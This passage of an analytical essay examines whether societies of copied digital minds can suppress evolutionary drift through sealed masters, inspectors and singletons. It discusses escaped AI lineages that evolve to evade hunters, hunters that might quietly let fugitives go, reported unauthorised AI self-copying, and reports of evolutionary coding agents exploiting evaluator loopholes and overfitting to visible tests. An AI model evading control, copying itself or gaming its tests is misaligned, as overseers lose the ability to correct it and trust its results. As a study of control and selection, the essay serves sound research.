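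This can happen even when every team is careful. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations' failures coincide.

The size of the problem is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear if analysts choose a different baseline for independence, or a different set of models and questions. Some questions would mislead almost any mind, so a group of varied minds would do little better on them than a group of copies.

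### Paying for inspectors

Hanson thought that finding and removing differences in values might be "quite expensive". Nobody has measured this for digital minds, but a rough calculation suggests that the interviews themselves could take little computing time. Suppose each mind works for a day, an interview takes one hour of computing time, and interviews expose half of the deviants questioned. Interviewing every mind would then use about 4% of the project's computing time. If deviants have a copying advantage of only 1%, interviewing 2% of the minds would use less than 0.1% of the computing time and still be enough to make existing deviant lines shrink.

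False alarms could do much more harm. If one mind in 100,000 is a deviant, and inspectors catch half the deviants but wrongly condemn 1% of the loyal minds, they will delete about 2,000 loyal minds for every deviant they catch. Each mistaken deletion loses at most a day's work if the project restarts its minds every night, but it could lose years of skill if the project lets them learn for years. Policing is therefore most harmful where minds have the most freedom to develop.

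Nightly restarts also use computing power, because each new copy has to read about what has happened since the project sealed its master. If reading takes one hour of a copy's ten-hour working life, it uses 10% of the project's computing power, and this share grows as the master gets older.

### A goal that nobody can correct

Sealing a master also preserves any mistake in its goal. Suppose the founders told the malaria minds to minimise deaths from malaria and forgot to mention other harms. A working copy notices that a cheap insecticide saves many lives but slowly poisons farm workers, and it concludes that the goal should take the workers into account. The project deletes the copy that night. Even if a later candidate for master reaches the same conclusion, the approvers will compare it with the first master and find that its goal has changed, but the comparison can't show them whether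 the change made the goal better or worse.

Many societies that accepted slavery in 1750 later came to see it as an atrocity. A society of copied minds whose values were fixed in 1750 could have gone on accepting slavery indefinitely.

If the founders of a sealed society gave it the wrong goal, natural selection wouldn't reliably correct the mistake. The society would do better to let its minds argue in writing for changes to the goal and to give someone the authority to accept them. But a persuasive mind with a bad goal could use the same procedure, so the founders have to weigh the risk that their own goal is wrong against the risk that its replacement would be worse.

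### Minds made to be deleted

A project that restarts a million minds every night deletes 365 million copies a year. If copies have interests, this could do very great moral harm, depending on whether each copy is a separate individual. If it is, the project ends a million lives a day. If tomorrow's copy instead continues the same life, each deletion destroys only a day's memories, which Hanson compares to forgetting a party.

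Shulman expected the members of a superorganism to consent to deletion. But the group would have selected and tested them for that willingness, so their consent is weaker evidence than consent from someone free to refuse. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* described a superorganism as "a lot more controlling of individuals than your average totalitarian dictatorship".

The project could store its old copies instead of deleting them. At one terabyte each, a million copies a day would fill 365 million terabytes a year, though storing only the differences between each copy and the master might take far less space. People could then run the copies again if they later decided that deletion was wrong. But someone could also steal the stored copies and restart minds that had changed from the master.

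Letting evolution continue also harms some minds, since Hanson's uploads face eviction when they can't pay for their hardware. But a successful upload can go on living, whereas a sealed project deletes even its best workers on schedule.

### What evolution buys

Engineers already use artificial evolution to find improvements, with people setting the tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple coding agent and let it and its descendants modify their own code. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same. The improvements also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of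 SWE-bench tasks with the original design and 59.5% with the evolved one.

Even low-scoring agents in the system's archive have some chance of becoming parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, and a council that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without the archive, always building on the latest working agent, it made less progress. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive whole lines of descent are, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Harris's lineage exponent is based on a similar idea.

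AlphaEvolve evolves programs rather than agents. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one evolved scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also improved on the best known solutions to about 20% of more than 50 open problems in mathematics. An update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system raised a model's success at finding feasible solutions to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%.

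In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only the most capable models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones too. They suggest that the cheaper models added useful variety by proposing different approaches.

They also concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding new combinations of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. Research on matrix multiplication fits this description. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known upper limit on the exponent. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in August 2026 by refining an existing method (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization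 and AlphaEvolve*).

Two months later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, trace the result to a new way of separating parts of a calculation that share a component. The result has no immediate practical use because the argument doesn't produce a competitive algorithm for matrices of any particular size (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026).

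Anyone can check and use a proof without copying the mind that found it. A society of sealed minds could therefore still benefit from such discoveries, provided its copies run long enough to make them and later copies can read the results.

### A race against a rival that keeps evolving

Suppose a society that has stopped evolving is ten times the size of a rival, but the rival grows 5% more in every period. The rival's size relative to the frozen society is multiplied by 1.05 each period, so it catches up after

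ln(10) / ln(1.05) = 2.303 / 0.0488 ≈ 47 periods.

The table gives the number of periods for other leads and growth advantages.

| Frozen society's initial lead | Rival grows 1% more | 5% more | 20% more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 231 | 47 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 694 | 142 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,388 | 283 | 76 |

Even a very large lead lasts a limited time, because increasing it from tenfold to a thousandfold only triples the number of periods before a rival catches up. Freezing is practical if there are no rivals or if the lead lasts until the work is done. In the first example, a malaria project that needs 30 periods could ignore the rival, but a society that wants to last forever would eventually be overtaken.

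Inspection alone would slow a society much less than freezing might. Suppose a society that could grow by 10% per period uses 5% of its computing power for inspectors and so grows by 9.5%. A rival that starts at a tenth of its size and grows by the full 10% would need about 505 periods to catch up.

Nobody knows how large an advantage evolution would give. AlphaEvolve evolved a scheduling program that saved 0.7% of computing power, and a rival would need about 330 gains of that size to make up a tenfold difference. A sealed society could also make such gains itself, because evolving a scheduling program doesn't require evolving the minds that use it.

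### Evolving in isolation

A society can allow some change without letting selection run freely. It can produce variants in isolation, test them and decide which to adopt, while its ordinary workers still come from a sealed master copy. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated computing environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every change. The agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents.

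The society can also vary its ideas without varying its minds. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using teams of AI agents to improve algorithms for quantum computers. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, reports that the teams all used the same family of models but worked on their own ideas before sharing results and dead ends. The teams reduced the resources needed for one arithmetic routine by a factor of more than 290, and a proof checker confirmed that the new designs worked.

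This approach still depends on how the winners are judged. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators instead of solving the problem. For example, if a condition should hold everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at selected points, a program can pass while breaking the condition between them.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four systems that evolve code. The researchers rescored some of the winning programs on hidden tests and found that two of the systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden test, while another lost 1,610 even though its visible score had improved.

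They also found about 30% of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines the systems had deleted. Judges may therefore have to reject the same bad change many times. If they wrongly accept it 1% of the time and it comes back 100 times, they have a 63% chance of accepting it at least once.

Designing a good test can take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

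Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests leave out a property such as safety, self-improvement could make the resulting faults worse over generations. Newer systems also give agents control over more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one, called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. If agents could rewrite the tests too, the society would no longer control which agents were selected.

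The malaria project can therefore adopt a new vaccine more easily than a new master, because it can test the vaccine in a clinical trial without trusting the mind that designed it. Judging a new master means judging what a mind wants, and the judges may share its blind spots. It would be reasonable to update the master rarely, even if the project falls somewhat behind.

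## Whether one power could suppress selection indefinitely

If a single power decided what gets copied everywhere, it could keep rivals from growing, and the malaria project could update its master copy as rarely as it liked without being overtaken. Bostrom wanted such a power, which he called a singleton, largely because it could control evolution. It is much easier to imagine a singleton doing this for a few centuries than for a billion years.

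Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent it. A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage, separate powers could agree on such bans and keep to them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors. If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming the previous ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more. Assadi doesn't defend particular figures, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future.

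### Setting what gets copied

A singleton could allow competition as long as it stopped the winners from leaving more copies. Suppose two lineages have 500 million minds each, and one earns enough to grow 1% faster per generation. The singleton could let that lineage keep its profits but cap both at 500 million. The richer lineage could then buy better hardware or more vaccines, but it couldn't add members.

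The power can enforce a cap like this without knowing what any mind wants, which is especially useful when goals are hard to read. But a cap on the whole lineage doesn't stop selection inside it, because a variant that copies itself faster can still crowd out its relatives. The power would also have to control copying within each lineage, for example by allowing copies only from a sealed master. And it would have to find every hidden computer, so it would need inspectors that everyone could trust.

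Shulman proposed a way to build such inspectors. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different stored mind, might want to restrict dangerous technology but not believe each other's inspectors. They could form joint teams that include copies from every lineage in the coalition. Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all members can examine the same sensor feeds. Each member also has its own way to alert the outside world, so one disloyal member can't suppress a report. The teams observe and test the whole population for violations.

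A country that admits such a team of inspectors exposes its secrets to potential enemies. Shulman proposes regularly resetting the inspectors to their saved states, which erases what they have seen, and limiting what they can send out. The coalition could grow into a singleton by adding more lineages. He thought digital minds would want to do this before they dispersed into space, after which it would no longer be feasible.

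Joint teams should be good at catching a lineage that cheats the others, since the others want to catch it. They are weaker against a change that every lineage misses or welcomes. A civilization descended from one malaria mind would have no second lineage to put on the team. It could keep some unrelated minds as inspectors, but then its inspectors wouldn't all share its goal.

### The case for very long stability

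Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that this part of his argument about AI was "pretty hand-wavy". No in-depth technical report supported it at the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote one the next year, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which makes its argument in four main steps.

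1. An institution can store a detailed statement of its goals digitally, in many places, and correct errors before they build up.
2. Written goals are ambiguous, so the institution can also store whole minds that understand them and consult those minds when a new situation arises.
3. AI systems can carry out the goals. They don't have to die and hand over to successors with other ideas, and the institution can check them against each other and restore them to an earlier state.
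4. If the institution has far more economic and military power than anyone else, it can defeat rebels and rivals. Storing copies in many places also lets it survive disasters.

They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years and perhaps much longer. They argued only that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. The conclusion assumes that people can build AI systems able to do nearly all human work and can make them pursue the intended goals.

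The first three steps are fairly convincing for minds the institution controls, if it can tell when a mind has drifted. Checksums, sealed masters and regular restarts would remove most of the heritable variation. The fourth step is harder to accept because it requires the institution to find and defeat every lineage that escapes.

### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, described what could happen beyond the reach of any such power. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch ships, which he calls seeds, towards other stars. Their values differ or can change, each colony makes its own decisions, and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. If a colony has R resources left after building its launch site, each seed costs C, and A seeds have to leave for one to survive the journey, the colony's number of surviving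 offspring is

G = R / (C × A).

The colonists at the front are those with the highest average speed that still keeps G, the average number of seeds from each colony that survive, at 1 or more. If the leaders had a G of 10, some of them could leave earlier with fewer seeds, still replace themselves and pull ahead. This would continue until G fell to 1.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years. Stars are ten light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and 99 in 100 are lost. Colonists who wait 100 years can launch about 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive, while those who wait 67 years can launch about 100, of which one survives. But by the time the patient colonists have crossed 1,000 light-years, the hasty ones have crossed almost 1,400. Colonists who set aside resources for happiness or medicine would have to wait longer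 still, so they wouldn't be at the frontier.

Hanson compares this process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Slower colonists could follow and use whatever the first wave left, though he concedes that he says little about them in his analysis. He estimates that a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume.

One power could try to prevent each of the conditions the model needs. If every colony made copies only from the same sealed master, colonists' values wouldn't vary. Longer journeys would also limit selection. *Space races* points out that the short settlement distances in Hanson's model mean many generations and a lot of room for selection, whereas long-range settlement takes few generations. Crossing ten billion light-years in steps of ten light-years takes a billion generations, while a probe sent directly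 from home takes one. This supports Shulman's expectation that his Eudaimonians would keep up with the Locusts. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era".

He later came to doubt that such coordination could last. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he expects a strong world government within a few centuries, partly because many people want one to manage overpopulation, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could ignore its rules and outcompete industries at home. Since the government couldn't approve distant decisions in time, it would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

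A single colony that escapes and keeps growing could undo all the government's other successes. Hanson expects this problem to get worse as colonies become more numerous and more distant, and as technology improves. A ban on colonization would limit the number of colonies, but it would leave every other star unclaimed, so any lineage that escaped would have no competitors.

### Control that selects for evasion

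Escaped minds could also hide nearby. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that unless controls on evolving AI are "100% efficient", they will select for the ability to evade them.

Suppose 10,001 copies escape, and in each round every copy is replaced by 20 new ones. The power's hunters destroy 96% of the new copies, so an ordinary copy leaves 0.8 survivors on average. One of the original escapees is harder to recognise, and the hunters destroy only 90% of its descendants, so each copy in that line leaves 2 on average. The total falls for nine rounds, to about 1,850, and the hunters seem to be winning. By round 20, about 115 ordinary copies and more than a million evasive ones remain. Being harder to recognise is an advantage only when copies are hunted, so without the hunters the evasive line would have remained one in 10,001 of the population.

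However, the hunters don't have to be perfect. If they had destroyed more than 95% of every kind of copy, every line would have shrunk. They have to stay ahead of the best evader that the fugitives produce before dying out, so a fast response to a small escape is much more likely to succeed than a slow response to a large one. Smallpox died out even though doctors never prevented every infection, but it is the only human disease anyone has eradicated.

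Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out. He expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Some computer viruses already alter their own code to avoid detection, and defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. Docile AIs could hunt the escaped ones. He thinks escaped AIs would threaten human existence only if one improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond.

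He acknowledges that early humans were an exception to the rule that neither side wins, since they drove several large animal species to extinction. But he argues that those animals faced a much more intelligent species, whereas escaped AIs would face other AIs. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into them, and that AIs bred for docility might do the same. Minds that escaped from the malaria project would probably also care about malaria at first, but selection would favour those that spent less time on it.

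Boudry's answer is a reasonable reply to fears of human extinction, but it weakens the case for permanent suppression, because an endless arms race means that selection never stops outside the power's control. The power could tolerate this if the fugitives always remained a small minority, much as bodies tolerate mutant clones, but it would have to keep them in check for as long as it wanted to last.

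### The arithmetic of permanence

Let h be the chance per year of an escape that the power can never reverse. If h stays the same, the chance of getting through t years without one is

(1 − h)^t ≈ e^(−ht).

If the power has a one-in-a-million risk of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10⁴³⁰. The table shows the highest annual risk the power can accept for a given chance of lasting a given time.

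| Time to last | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

For a power to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the annual risk of failure across its whole civilization has to be about one in ten billion. If a million colonies each had that risk, and the risks were independent, the total would be about one in 10,000 per year, and the power would more likely than not fail within 7,000 years.

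Testing could not show that a risk is this small, because a thousand years without an escape would be unsurprising even if the annual risk were one in 10,000. There is also no reason to think the risk would start out low. According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

But escapes don't have to be permanent. If one happens every century and the power recaptures all but one in 10,000 fugitive lineages, the annual risk of irreversible escape is one in a million. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to recapture all but about one in 95 million. The power could improve its odds by keeping a full record of each escape and closing the gap that allowed it.

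The risk could therefore fall over time. Suppose it is one in 1,000 per year in the first century and halves every century after that. The expected number of irreversible escapes is 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second, 0.025 in the third and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.2. The power would then have about an 82% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at one in 1,000 per year, the power would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

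Getting better at avoiding failure doesn't guarantee that a power can last indefinitely, because its yearly risk of failure may fall too slowly. Suppose the risk is one in 1,000 in year 100, one in 10,000 in year 1,000 and one in 100,000 in year 10,000, always inversely proportional to the power's age. A power that has survived to year 100 then has a 40% chance of reaching a million years and a 20% chance of reaching a billion. The chance keeps falling towards zero, because the small yearly risks add up without limit.

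The risk could also rise, because a growing civilization has more places to watch, and lineages that escape and survive may learn how its defences work. So a power can last indefinitely only if its defences keep improving quickly enough against opponents that are also improving.

### A world government with no rivals

Hanson also worries about what happens if the power succeeds. *Will World Government Rot?* observes that some systems innovate and grow while others decay and die, and suggests that global governance could make the whole world more like the systems that decay. A singleton that decayed would have no neighbouring societies to gain ground on it and replace it.

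In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson explains how competent government could harm a culture. Governments used to be fairly bad at running most areas of life, so these were left to competition, which weeded out harmful customs. A more competent government could do without much of that competition, and its culture could then drift into dysfunction. Hanson thinks futarchy, a system he invented, could be this competent. Under futarchy, people would choose measurable goals and let betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them.

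*Beware Competent World Govt* describes a hypothetical futarchy whose goals are to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while its population shrank "comfortably toward extinction". Hanson doesn't think this is inevitable, because the same system could pursue a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization couldn't achieve.

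His argument applies best to minds that learn their values from each other. A sealed master can't absorb a new custom, so a civilization restarted from one would be much less likely to drift in this way. But if the malaria project's rules about reports or promotions gradually got worse, there would be no better-run project to overtake it, so a singleton that suppresses selection has to find its own mistakes.

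Values might eventually stop changing even if the singleton fell. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, distinguishes two ways values could become fixed. An immortal power could prevent all deviations, or competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. If an escaped lineage defeated the malaria singleton, selection might eventually produce goals as permanent as the singleton's, though nobody would have chosen them.

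### Whether the rulers' own staff evolve

Shulman's singleton would regularly replace its soldiers, police and officials from saved states, so they would leave no descendants and couldn't evolve.

Selection could still act on which masters the power uses. Suppose it employs two departments of inspectors, each copied from a different sealed master, and sizes them according to how many violations each reports. One master is slightly quicker to suspect disloyalty, so its department grows 10% more each year than the other. After 25 years, it is more than ten times as large. Neither master has changed, but the power has become more suspicious and probably deletes more loyal minds. As with the ten masters that competed for hardware, fixed shares would prevent this.

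Officials in different places may also need to learn different things, so Hanson's point about local adaptation in *Shulman On Superorgs* applies to them too. If the power keeps experienced officials because they know their district, it also keeps any new goals they have acquired.

The arms race makes this problem worse, because hunters restarted from an old master will fall behind fugitives that keep evolving. If the power made its most successful hunters the next master, it would be selecting for minds that catch many fugitives. A hunter that quietly let a few go would have more to catch later, and so might look the most successful. It would be safer to leave the hunters' minds unchanged and improve their tools, testing the tools on captured lineages. That should work as long as better tools can make up for the fugitives' greater experience.

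Even if a power's staff never evolved, selection could have shaped its goals before it took control. Shulman warned that competition might already have given digital minds quite inhuman values by the time they created a singleton. Assadi similarly points out that when people or minds finally get to choose their future, competition may have changed the values that guide their choice. The malaria minds could avoid this only by securing control over copying before their goal began to change.
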